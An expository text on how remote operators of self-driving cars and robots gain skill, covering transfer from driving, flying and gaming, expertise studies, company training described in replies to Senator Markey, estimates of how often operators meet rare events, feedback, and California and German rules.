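Like the look-alike lorries discussed earlier, the false alarm makes operators check before they act. TNO (2022), a Dutch research organisation, found only a trend suggesting that one form of stall training helped pilots tell stalls from other situations. The false alarm also helps expose operators who simply keep the robot still whenever anything looks odd. They will be right in four of the six practice versions, but will leave a robot in the road in version 4 and delay a delivery for no reason in version 6. A total score of 67% would not show these errors, so the trainer should look at each version separately.

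New operators should first repeat version 1, with a warning, until they can stop the robot without searching for the control. The trainer can then mix all six versions into ordinary simulated deliveries without warning. If one delivery in ten contains a version and each delivery takes three minutes, covering all six takes 60 deliveries, or three hours. Putting a failure in every delivery would cut this to 18 minutes, but operators would again know to expect one.

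The held-back version tests whether operators learned to compare sources or only to look at the clock. The clock shows nothing wrong this time, but an operator who compares sources should notice that the slabs and the speed display disagree. Because stopping is also the safe guess here, the assessor should ask which reading was false and time that answer separately from the braking.

The company could test whether variety helped by giving a second group the same three hours of training with the same number of failures, all of them version 1 and all announced. Both groups would then face version 1 with a warning and the held-back version without one. If the second group did better on version 1 but worse on the held-back version, the result would match the pattern that Schmidt and Bjork describe.

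A held-back version surprises each operator only once, and colleagues may talk about it. A retest six months later therefore needs a new version, such as a rear camera that shows the view from a different robot. Six versions also cannot cover everything that might go wrong. A review for the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, makes the same point about pilots and recommends teaching them skills they can adapt to many situations. In Landman's experiment, however, pilots adapted best to failures that shared a principle with what they had practiced, so a course on camera failures may not help an operator much when a robot's brakes fail.

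## Whether driving, flying or gaming experience helps people operate robots

When a company hires its first remote operators, hardly any applicants will have worked with its robots before, but they may have driven a van, flown an aircraft or spent years playing video games. How much this experience helps depends on transfer of training and probably differs from one part of the job to another.

A robot operator has to handle the controls, interpret camera views, judge where things are in space, know the road or the task, and know how that model of robot tends to fail. A van driver knows about traffic but may never have steered with a joystick. A gamer is used to joysticks and to seeing a world through a screen, but may not know what a reversing light means. Neither would know the robot's common errors, such as whether it often mistakes shadows for kerbs.

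### Near and far transfer

In 2002, the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed a way to describe how much a new task differs from the one a person learned. The difference depends partly on what the person has to transfer. A fixed routine, such as pulling a particular lever, applies to fewer tasks than a principle, such as slowing down when something blocks the view. The difference also depends on whether the person has to remember the skill unprompted, and whether researchers look for a change in speed, accuracy or approach.

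The rest of the difference is in the context, which Barnett and Ceci divided into six dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to a van driver who takes a job operating robots.

| Dimension | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Road traffic | Stacking shelves in a warehouse |
| Physical context | In the vehicle | In a control room miles away |
| Time | The day after driving | After years without driving |
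| Purpose | Making deliveries | Playing a game |
| Social context | Working alone, as before | Sharing decisions with other operators |
| Modality | Steering by hand | Clicking "yes" or "no" |

A job can be close to someone's past experience on some dimensions and far from it on others. Remote assistance at a road junction is close to van driving in knowledge domain, but far from it in physical context and modality. The scheme has no common unit for adding these distances, so it can't predict how much of a skill will transfer, but it shows why "driving experience" is too broad a description. *Influence of action video gaming on spatial representation in the haptic modality* notes, citing Barnett and Ceci, that practice usually improves the practised task and hardly any others.

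### What a driver loses at a screen

Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, reviewed how remote driving differs from driving in the car. The remote driver sees a flat, lower-quality picture with fewer depth cues. It weakens motion parallax, for example, which is the way nearby things seem to move past faster than distant ones. Any sound from the street is poorer and competes with control room noise. The remote driver also cannot feel the car accelerate or lean.

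Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, recommend asking remote drivers about the slope of the road and the car's speed, because drivers normally get some of this information through their bodies. Losing it may hinder experienced drivers more than novices who never learned to use it. Pilots who move from crewed aircraft to drones have a similar problem, because they have learned to notice changes in engine noise and seat movement.

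The picture also arrives late. Mutzenich and colleagues cite a telecommunications company's claim that a delay of more than 50 milliseconds makes the picture too old for useful interaction. At 30 mph, a car covers about 67 centimetres in that time. Driving experience could make longer delays harder to handle at first, because a driver who is used to an immediate response may keep turning the wheel when nothing seems to happen, and turn the car too far.

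Remote operators also usually haven't seen what led up to the request, and finding out can take time. Mutzenich and colleagues cite field trials by Scholtz and colleagues with semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain. Operators took about 29 seconds to gain awareness when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, but 162 seconds on average when it could not give the cause. Some of that gap may be because the unexplained problems were harder. But if diagnosis takes most of the time, knowing how the robot tends to fail should save more time than skill with the controls.

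Remote operators can also gain information. The vehicle's sensors may detect things that a driver inside it would miss, and other vehicles in the fleet can report a closed road. Someone who has only driven cars will have to learn to use this information.

Driving experience does help people interpret road scenes on a screen to some extent. Experienced drivers beat novices on several of the video hazard tests described earlier, but they had no vehicle to control. These results therefore support hiring drivers as remote assistants, who interpret a scene, more than as remote drivers, who also have to steer using delayed video.

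### Pilots and gamers flying drones

Much of the research on gamers is about operating drones, because armed forces were short of drone operators and wondered whether operators had to be pilots. McKinley, McIntire and Funke (2011) compared experienced pilots, experienced gamers and a control group, 30 people in all, on eight tasks relevant to unmanned flight. The pilots did best at managing several systems at once, while the gamers did best at finding, identifying and tracking targets. The pilots and gamers did about equally well on a simulated drone landing, and better than the control group.

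These results fit the idea that skills transfer to the parts of a new job that resemble the old one. Pilots divide their attention between instruments, and many games reward players for spotting and following targets. But the groups were so small that a few unusually good players could have affected the results, and the tasks covered only parts of the work, not whole missions.

Later studies found similar links between gaming and performance. In *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress*, 101 people each spent an hour supervising several simulated drones, and those with more gaming expertise did better on a demanding surveillance task. In *Gaming experience predicts UAS operator performance and workload*, Ferraro, Mouloua and colleagues report a similar link in simulated search and rescue.

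In *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*, Wheatcroft, Breckell and Adams-White gave 60 gamers, private pilots and professional pilots 21 decisions to make during a simulated cargo flight. The gamers and professional pilots were the most confident, but confidence is a poor basis for hiring, as Kahneman's experience in the Israeli army showed. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Do Gamers Make Better Drone Operators Than Pilots?*, these gamers had used flight simulations, so their experience was closer to the task than that of someone who plays football games.

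Flying experience may also be linked to better spatial judgment. In *Navigation Experience and Mental Representations of the Environment*, pilots and non-pilots explored a virtual town and then judged the directions between places in it. The pilots' average error was 44 degrees and the non-pilots' was 65, while guessing would give about 90. Both groups played video games about twice a week, so the amount of gaming does not explain the difference. But half of the pilots who gamed used flight simulators, compared with 7% of the non-pilots who gamed. The difference in error was only just significant (p = 0.047), and people with a good sense of direction may be more likely to become pilots.

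### Whether games teach the skill or attract the skilled

Kathryn Feltman tested 92 undergraduates on tasks that resemble piloting. Action gamers did better than non-gamers on many of them, and students who received training did better than those who did not. The gamers' advantage may not come from gaming itself, because people choose whether to play, and those who are already good at following fast-moving objects probably enjoy games more.

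An invented example shows how large an effect this choice can have. Of 100 applicants, 50 have strong spatial ability and 50 have weak. Thirty of the strong group play games, but only 10 of the weak group do. In a robot driving test, 80% of the strong group pass and 40% of the weak group, and gaming makes no difference to anyone's result. The pass rates are then

gamers: (30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.4) / 40 = 70%

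non-gamers: (20 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4) / 60 = 53%

The gamers are 17 percentage points ahead, although they learned nothing useful from games. The employer could still use gaming as a rough sign of ability, but buying games for the staff would waste money. Once the employer had measured spatial ability directly, asking about games would add no information.

*Enhancing perceptual and attentional skills requires common demands* describes an experiment in which 55 students who rarely played video games were randomly assigned to four groups, each training on a video game. The researchers concluded that playing a game improves performance on another task only if the two make common demands. A fast shooting game might therefore help someone notice a pedestrian at the edge of the picture, but there is no reason to expect it to teach them who has priority at a junction.

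AVweb's *Video Games Help Fighter Pilots* reports that Israeli flight cadets in a game-playing group did better in real flying tests than other cadets. The games probably helped if instructors chose who played, but if the cadets chose for themselves, the two groups may have differed from the start, as in the comparisons of gamers with non-gamers.

Any early advantage may also shrink with practice. *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment* (2025) examined military candidates who tried to keep a target in their sights in two computer tests. Adults tended to score higher the more often they used flight simulators, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.21 on one test and 0.22 to 0.32 on the other. Even the highest correlation corresponds to about 10% of the variation in scores. The correlations tended to weaken as candidates repeated the tests, perhaps because those with less gaming experience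 improved faster. Among enlisted candidates, there was no significant correlation.

Keyhole surgery offers a comparison for robots that handle objects, because the surgeon moves long instruments while watching a screen. *Are gamers better laparoscopic surgeons?* found that medical students who scored higher on video games during the study also tended to do better on practice tasks with these instruments. Most of their questionnaire answers about gaming were unrelated to performance, but years of gaming and owning a console were related. In *Does Video Gaming Affect Orthopaedic Skills Acquisition?*, gamers were no better than non-gamers at the start and did not learn measurably faster. This evidence is only suggestive because robot arms differ from surgical instruments, but it is a reason to test people's skill instead of asking about their hobbies.

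### Knowing when to leave a robot alone

Driving and gaming don't teach people the weaknesses of a particular robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied what difference this knowledge makes by having 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel maps. Eleven were novices with little or no experience of robotics, eleven knew something about robotics or AI but were new to the simulator, and five were experienced users who had worked with the simulator for one to five years.

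Each person could intervene once per map by marking a place for the robot to go. Everyone watched the same recording up to that point, so the robot's behavior could not explain differences in timing. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot explored after each intervention.

Novices stepped in earliest, often as soon as the robot stalled or came close to a wall. The intermediate and experienced users waited longer and intervened closer to when the robot was actually stuck. Their explanations suggest they were giving it time to recover. One intermediate user waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved a problem by itself in that time.

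An employer who judged these operators by speed would therefore have rated the novices best. But an experienced user, like the fire commander who held back the foam, may have seen the problem at once and decided to wait. Waiting is suitable in a tunnel, but a robot stuck halfway across a road may need help immediately, even if it would free itself in 20 seconds.

The statistical evidence for the difference in timing is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues report 96 error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating random variation. Twenty-seven people on four maps give 108 intervention times, and subtracting the 12 averages (three groups on four maps) leaves 96. That would be correct if each time came from a different person. But someone who is impatient on one map is probably impatient on the next, so a comparison between groups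 should be based on the 27 people, which leaves 24 degrees of freedom after subtracting the three group averages.

The reported test statistic for expertise was F = 5.35. If r is the typical correlation between one person's times on different maps, a rough correction is

corrected F = F / (1 + 3r)

If the correlation (r) is 0.2, this calculation gives F = 3.34, just below the 3.40 needed for significance with 27 people in three groups. A correlation of that size is plausible, so the difference in timing may be real, but it would take a larger study to confirm it. The experienced users' average is especially uncertain because there were only five of them.

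Experience also seems to have affected where people sent the robot. On one map, novices and intermediate users directed it into a narrow tunnel where it would struggle, while experienced users steered it away. Jiang and colleagues report that the robot explored more after help from experienced or intermediate users than after help from novices or no help. Their p-values for these comparisons are below 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with the p-value of 0.036 from the overall test of the same data.

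It is also unclear whether the novices did worse because they stepped in too early or because they chose poor destinations. The researchers could find out by rerunning the simulation with the novices' destinations but the experienced users' timing. On one of the four maps, the robot did better alone than with human help.

The novices did not realize they were doing badly. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced users 6.8 and intermediate users 4.2. An interviewer who relied on confidence could not have distinguished the novices from the experienced users, and would have rejected the intermediate users, who gave more useful help than the novices did.

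### From ground robots to drones

Someone who has learned to supervise one kind of robot may later have to supervise another. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people watch a simulated car and a simulated drone as up to three other vehicles converged on each, then rate their own awareness with SART. With camera views alone, the average score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, and people also found the drone more demanding.

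Danger could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone, but from only eight positions on one level around the car, so the result does not show that drones are always harder to supervise. A vest that vibrated to show the direction of danger raised people's self-ratings for both vehicles, so a display may be able to replace some of the bodily information that remote operators lose. But self-ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

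The experiment provides almost no evidence about prior experience. Only four of the 18 participants had used the simulator before, too few to settle whether experience matters. The researchers included them because they expected experience not to matter in a task that involved only watching and reporting. The eye-movement studies described earlier give reason to doubt this, since experience can change what people notice even when they have nothing to control.

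The experiment also did not test whether practice with one vehicle helps with the other. Everyone supervised both, in an order that varied with scheduling. Researchers could test this by having one group practise with the car while another spends the same time on something unrelated, then having both groups supervise the drone. If the first group understood the drone's surroundings sooner, practice with the car helped.

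### What experience is worth in hiring

An employer should give most weight to experience that is similar to the job and takes a long time to acquire. A new operator can probably learn to use a joystick in a few hours, so existing skill with one helps little after the first week. Learning what pedestrians do near a stopped bus takes much longer, so driving experience is more valuable for operating robots on or beside roads. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from hazard tests rather than remote operators at work.

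Experience with the same type of vehicle is a stronger reason to choose an operator. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, skilled operators of armoured vehicles scored 79 on SAGAT and beginners scored 72. The gap is modest and may partly reflect who stays in the job. Still, someone who has supervised other robots should at least know that robots sometimes recover by themselves, as the intermediate users in the tunnel experiment seemed to know.

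Flying experience may help an operator who has to watch several vehicles or follow procedures under pressure, but a pilot still has to learn about streets. Gaming experience is a reason to let an applicant take a test, but the lack of it is a poor reason to reject someone. If fewer women than men among the applicants play games, requiring gaming experience would also exclude women who could have done the job well.

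The safest approach is to test applicants on tasks from the job. An employer hiring a remote assistant could show applicants videos from a robot's camera, stop each video after a different delay, and ask what is happening and what could happen next. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked ten people similar questions about driving videos, but for research rather than hiring.

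Applicants for remote driving jobs should also take a steering test, using a video feed with a realistic delay. The employer should give each applicant several attempts and look mainly at the later ones. Suppose a gamer finishes a course in 60 seconds on the first attempt and 50 on the fifth, while a van driver improves from 90 seconds to 48. The gamer is 30 seconds faster on the first attempt, but the van driver is 2 seconds faster on the fifth and also has experience driving on roads.

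## What practice remote operators get

An applicant who passes a good hiring test is still new to the robot, so most of their knowledge has to come from training and the work itself. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey, who wants safety standards for remote assistance, asked seven companies that run self-driving cars or trucks how they use remote operators. All seven replied and described how they prepare people for the job.

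### What the companies say they teach

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the truck company's programme of coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments. The table compares this programme with what the other six companies wrote.

| Company | Before live work | Later training and checks | Background sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice | Performance measures; investigation of errors | Five years' driving; some staff are former commercial drivers |
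| May Mobility | Multi-day course, simulations, then supervised work with live vehicles | Managers watch shifts; poorly handled sessions become simulations | Remote operations experience |
| Motional | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work | Regular training on new situations | Not stated |
| Nuro | A qualification programme, with no details | Performance monitoring | Clean driving record |
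| Tesla | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, then simulated cases | Random audits; coaching off duty if someone lacks knowledge | Ride-hailing or similar experience preferred |
| Waymo | Lectures, shadowing, simulations, supervised live work | Monthly coaching; recertification every six months | Five years' clean driving record; spatial test |
| Zoox | Training that meets California's rules, with few details | Regular tests; training for new tools and areas | Computer and communication skills |

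These are self-reports. Lawyers and government relations staff signed most of the letters, and they had good reason to make the training sound thorough. No letter gives the number of hours spent in simulation, the share of trainees who fail, or the number of dangerous situations a trainee practises, so Motional's 60 days could include hundreds of difficult scenes or only a few.

Waymo's letter has the most detail. The company certifies its remote assistants, which it calls agents, separately for each type of request, and they must pass a test on that type before handling it live. Simulations replay recorded events, so trainees see the kind of picture they will see at work. Certifying people by request type makes sense because professional skill tends to be uneven across tasks.

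In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against a best practice for remote assistance published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. According to Waymo, the auditors spent several days at one of its sites watching training and daily operations, and confirmed that the programme followed the best practice. Such an audit can show that training happens as described, but not that it makes agents better at judging a street scene.

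Senator Edward J. Markey also asked the seven companies how often people help the vehicles, and all of them refused to disclose this, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. His office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replies that the number of requests is a poor guide to how well its software drives, because cars send requests even when they could proceed confidently without help. Neither argument addresses how much practice operators get. Judging that would require knowing how many requests of each type a person answers in an hour.

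### The easy cases go first

Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting past unusual static obstacles. The share fell to about 6% after its cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding objects.

These percentages do not show how many requests the cars sent. Suppose the cars used to send 100 requests over a certain distance, 90 about static obstacles and 10 about other things. If they still send those 10, and those now make up 94% of the total, they send fewer than 11 requests in all, with at most one about a static obstacle. But the cars may also have started driving in harder places and sending more requests of other kinds. In either case, a course that kept the 2022 mix would devote 90% of its practice to a type of request that now makes up only 6% of the total.

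Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that designers leave operators the tasks they cannot automate predicts this change. A programmer can describe a blocked lane fairly completely, but it is harder to describe every way a flustered steward might wave traffic through a street party. Bainbridge also concluded that experienced manual workers who move to supervising automation bring skills that later recruits will not have. She added that the most successful automation may require the most investment in training, because operators so rarely get to practise.

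Aurora has retrained some of its vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote assistance specialists. They can draw on their experience in the cab when a truck sends a request about an unusual road closure. If driverless trucks become common, fewer applicants will have that experience, and the company will have to teach more of what drivers learn in the cab.

Operators' own answers may speed up the change. Motional says that path plans reviewed by its agents can become training data that reduces the need for assistance. The software is therefore likely to learn first from the situations that operators handle often and well. An operator might spend six months getting good at guiding cars round skips and then stop receiving requests about them. Companies should base their courses on recent requests and update them regularly, with extra practice on the requests the software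 still cannot handle.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where an operator usually stays with one process. Remote assistants serve a whole fleet, which could make the problem less severe. If better software halves the number of requests per mile, a company can have each assistant cover twice as many miles. The assistants are then as busy as before and meet the remaining hard cases twice as often. But if the company keeps the same number of assistants per mile, they have less to do.

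### How often one operator meets a rare event

The number of times an operator meets a particular kind of event in a year is roughly

encounters = fleet miles per agent-hour × hours worked × events per mile × share reaching a person

Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week and that about 70 agents are on duty at any time. There are 168 hours in a week, so the fleet drives

4,000,000 / (70 × 168) ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour.

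An agent who works an assumed 1,800 hours a year therefore covers about 612,000 miles. If cars came across a fallen power line once every million miles and always asked a person what to do, the average agent would deal with 0.6 of them a year, and slightly more than half of agents would see none.

The company as a whole would see about 208 fallen power lines a year, or four a week. On most occasions, the person who answers could be seeing one for the first time, though managers might reasonably think of it as a familiar problem their staff can handle.

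The next table shows how this changes under different conditions. The last column assumes that everyone stays in the job for exactly two years, new people join at a steady rate, and the events occur at random.

| Situation | Encounters per operator per year | Events answered by someone who has never handled one |
|---|---|---|
| 70 agents, every event reaches a person | 0.61 | 58% |
| Only one event in five reaches a person | 0.12 | 89% |
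| Seven specialists on duty handle every event | 6.1 | 8% |
| Fleet miles grow by a third, still 70 agents | 0.82 | 49% |
| 1,000 agents on duty | 0.04 | 96% |

The specialist team makes the largest difference. Waymo has such a team, which responds to collisions and other complex events. Its members are the company's most senior assistants, and all work in the United States. Waymo does not give the team's size, so the seven specialists in the table are invented. But only about half of the 70 agents on duty are in the United States, so at most about 35 specialists can be on duty. If the team handled every fallen power line, each member would see at least 1.2 a year on average.

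A specialist team helps only if the right requests reach it. Waymo's system sends each request to an agent certified for that type, so the choice of agent depends on how the software classifies the problem. If it misclassifies a power line as a branch, the request will go to someone certified for ordinary obstacles. General agents therefore need enough practice with rare dangers to recognise them and pass them on, even if they never have to resolve them.

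The other half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines for vendor companies that Waymo supervises, and do not handle the most complex tasks. However skilled they become, they cannot join the specialist team without moving to the United States. Waymo may therefore be unable to use some of its most experienced agents on the cases where experience matters most.

Fleet growth gives each agent more practice only if miles driven grow faster than the number of agents. Waymo's fleet had over 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and nearly 4,000 by October, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026). If miles grew by the same proportion and the company still had 70 agents on duty, the number of power lines each agent encounters a year would rise from 0.61 to 0.82. If the company hired agents in proportion to the fleet, the number would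 not change.

The last row of the table uses a staffing ratio from an earlier version of California's SB 1246. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, that version would have required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three driverless passenger vehicles. If that ratio applied to 3,000 vehicles in service at once, 1,000 people would be on duty, and each would meet a fallen power line about once in 23 years. A car that needed help would probably get it sooner, but from someone with much less practice.

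Operators' experience also depends on how long they stay in the job, but none of the letters states their tenure or pay. With Waymo's 70 agents, if everyone left after one year, 75% of power-line cases would go to someone who had never handled one. If everyone stayed for five years, this would fall to 31%. A company with high turnover therefore loses much of its experience with rare events, even if every replacement passes the same certification tests.

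Training can make up for much of this lack of live practice. A trainer with recordings of 208 power lines could choose 20, mix them with ordinary requests and have every agent practise them in an afternoon. An average agent would take 33 years to meet that many in live work. Waymo's simulator already replays recorded events, though the letter does not say how many are rare.

Smaller companies have far fewer recordings to choose from. By March 2026, Nuro had driven a total of 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads, so at the same rate it would have met fewer than two power lines. Companies could solve this by sharing recordings, which would also help operators who move from one company to another. Commercial secrecy makes sharing harder. Most of the seven companies cited it when they declined to answer some of the senator's questions.

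For some tasks, operators get no practice on the job. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's operators can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph, but only as a last resort. An operator may first need such a tool months after last practising with it, and may have forgotten some of the steps by then. Operators therefore need more frequent refreshers on these tasks than on routine ones.

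### What operators find out afterwards

A Waymo agent's interaction with a car typically lasts seconds. If the car follows the agent's advice, the agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car. Unless the software shows what the first car did next, the agent does not learn whether the advice was right. The letter does not mention such a display.

Waymo also says that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. An agent may have just decided that a parked lorry is safe to pass when the request disappears. The agent has judged a real scene but cannot learn from it without knowing what happened. The company could let the agent finish answering, then show ten seconds of video of what happened next. The video would be better feedback than the car's decision, because the car may have taken a risk and been lucky.

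These disappearing requests can also distort measures of performance. Waymo measures how accurately and how quickly agents answer. In an invented example, two agents each open 100 requests, and the software can resolve 80 of them by itself within five seconds. Dana answers every request in four seconds. She gets 99% of those 80 right and 80% of the 20 harder ones. Luis takes eight seconds, so the 80 easier requests disappear before he answers. He gets 90% of the harder ones right.

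Dana's overall score is

(80 × 0.99 + 20 × 0.80) / 100 ≈ 95%

while Luis scores 90%. Dana looks both faster and more accurate, but Luis is better at the requests for which the car actually needs a person. A company that rewards speed and total accuracy would encourage Luis to work like Dana. It should instead compare the two on the same requests, or only on those the software could not resolve.

Remote agents could get some of the fastest feedback available when a car rejects their advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. If the agent's screen marked the cyclist as the reason for the delay, the agent would learn within seconds what they had missed. Without an explanation, they might assume the car was being too cautious.

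Agents also get feedback from supervisors. Waymo's team leads hold monthly coaching sessions based on a sample of past requests, and Tesla's leads audit cases at random. Random checks can catch common mistakes but usually miss rare ones. Suppose an agent answers 2,000 requests a month and makes a dangerous mistake in four of them without causing a crash. A random sample of 20 has only about a 4% chance of including any of the four. Reviewers should therefore check more requests from dangerous situations, along with a random sample of the rest.

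May Mobility looks for sessions that an agent could have handled better, builds a simulation of each event, and counsels the agent individually. Others can then use the simulation for practice. This is probably the most useful kind of feedback in the seven letters. But if every simulation comes from a poorly handled session, trainees may learn that the obvious answer is always wrong. Adding similar scenes in which the obvious answer was right would make them look for what distinguishes the two kinds of scene.

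Feedback also depends on people admitting mistakes. Waymo removes an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires remedial training before the agent returns. This protects the public from someone who may repeat the error, but it gives agents a reason to keep quiet about mistakes nobody else has noticed. Aurora says it does not punish staff for reporting safety concerns, and that it may change its tools or processes after investigating an error.

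### What the rules require

The Markey report notes that the United States has no federal standards for these operations. California updated its rules on 28 April 2026, and the California State Assembly (2026) calls the revision the most significant since 2018. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules, a company may assign a request for remote assistance only to someone it has trained and certified for that type of request. The training must cover the automated driving system, the tools, and when to pass a problem to someone else. The company must also assess each person's readiness and give the DMV a course outline.

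The rules for remote drivers are stricter: a driver needs a permit from the department, three years with a valid licence and a good driving record. For both jobs, the company decides how long the training lasts and how many situations it covers. The state doesn't require refresher training at set intervals for either job, so Waymo's six-monthly recertification goes further than the state requires.

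SB 1246, which becomes operative in July 2028, adds little about training operators. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the enacted version requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The requirement no longer covers remote assistants, so Waymo can keep using its staff in the Philippines. The enacted version also drops the one-to-three staffing ratio. Companies will have to send the department quarterly data on crashes, immobilised vehicles and responses to emergencies, but the bill's summary does not mention a count of ordinary requests for assistance.

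The senator's office objects that Waymo's overseas agents hold foreign driving licences instead of American ones. The concern is reasonable, because someone who learned to drive in Manila may have no schema for a school bus with its stop arms out. Waymo says it trains these agents in local road rules. A licence is also a weak safeguard, because it shows only that someone once passed a general driving test. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was working in Michigan. Testing all agents, wherever they live, on recorded scenes from the streets where the cars operate would measure their readiness better.

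Germany's rules come closer to providing feedback. They give the remote assistant's job to a "technical supervisor", whose qualifications are set by an ordinance. If a car cannot continue and makes an emergency manoeuvre to reach a safe stop, the supervisor must find out what caused the manoeuvre and whether it was necessary before the car leaves that stopped state. Shi and colleagues describe this as a duty rather than training, but a supervisor who investigates each stop should learn when the automation stops for good reason. The duty covers only these emergency manoeuvres, so a supervisor could still approve many other risky manoeuvres without learning how close the car came to a crash.

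Since December 2025, Germany has also allowed remote driving on public roads, under a five-year ordinance. Shi and colleagues note that remote drivers and remote assistants may need different skills and training, and leave the question to future research.

Voluntary standards fill some of the gap. The AVSC practice that TÜV SÜD used includes guidance on training remote assistants. The British guide BSI Flex 1887 covers human factors in operating vehicles remotely, but it was written for tests and trials of early-stage technology. Standards for trials may not suit a service with thousands of vehicles, where the main difficulty is giving hundreds of people practice with events that each of them rarely faces.

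### Robots in shops and on pavements

Senator Markey wrote only to vehicle companies, so his inquiry produced no similar account of the people who operate delivery, shop or humanoid robots. The same calculation, with a suitable unit of work, can still show what to ask their employers.

Suppose an operator looks after 20 shop robots that each put 60 items an hour on the shelves. In a working year of 1,800 hours, the robots handle about 2.2 million items. If a bottle gets wedged behind a shelf once in every 100,000 items, the operator deals with this about 22 times a year. An operator with ten delivery robots that travel at 3 mph covers only 54,000 miles a year, even if the robots never stop, so an event that happens once in a million miles would occur about once in 19 years. Delivery robot operators may still have to help often, because pavements may produce far more trouble per mile than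 roads. Waymo's figures therefore cannot show how much practice these operators get.

How much operators learn from practice also depends on the kind of control they have. Someone who moves a humanoid robot's arm directly can see straight away whether the bottle is standing or has fallen over, and this feedback on each attempt may help them become skilled quite quickly. An operator who only approves the robot's plan and then moves on to another shop could approve thousands of plans without learning which ones worked.

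### Whether the job can produce experts

Whether any of these jobs can produce experts depends on the quality of the cues, how many relevant cases operators see, how varied those cases are, and whether operators learn the outcomes. Cues are an unusual difficulty in remote assistance because the software tends to request help when its confidence is low, so operators are likely to get cases in which the obvious cues are missing or contradictory. Compared with a driver, who sees many lorries that are clearly unloading, a remote assistant sees more of the doubtful ones.

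People may still recognise useful cues that the software misses. For example, a row of folding chairs along a kerb may mean that a parade is about to start. An employer could check whether operators have this advantage by having them predict what happens next in recorded requests that the software could not resolve. If even the best operators do little better than chance, more experience is unlikely to help, and the car should wait or stop somewhere safe.

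Someone can work many hours as a remote operator and still see few relevant cases. Some of Waymo's requests only involve checking whether a passenger is in the car or whether the cabin is clean. An agent who has spent two years on these requests may still know very little about junctions. Employers should therefore record experience by type of situation, much as pilots log hours on each type of aircraft.

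Remote assistants may see more variety than drivers do. A commuter drives the same streets every day, while an assistant in a general pool could see a junction in Phoenix and then a steep hill in San Francisco. But an assistant certified for only one narrow type of request would lose much of that variety. Moving assistants through several types over a year would restore it, though each person would need more training.

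Remote assistants can probably become experts at common requests if their employers show them the outcomes. Most companies already log or record these sessions, so they could do this without new technology. A few years of ordinary work would not give operators enough practice with rare events, even with perfect feedback, so they would have to get most of that practice from recordings and simulations.
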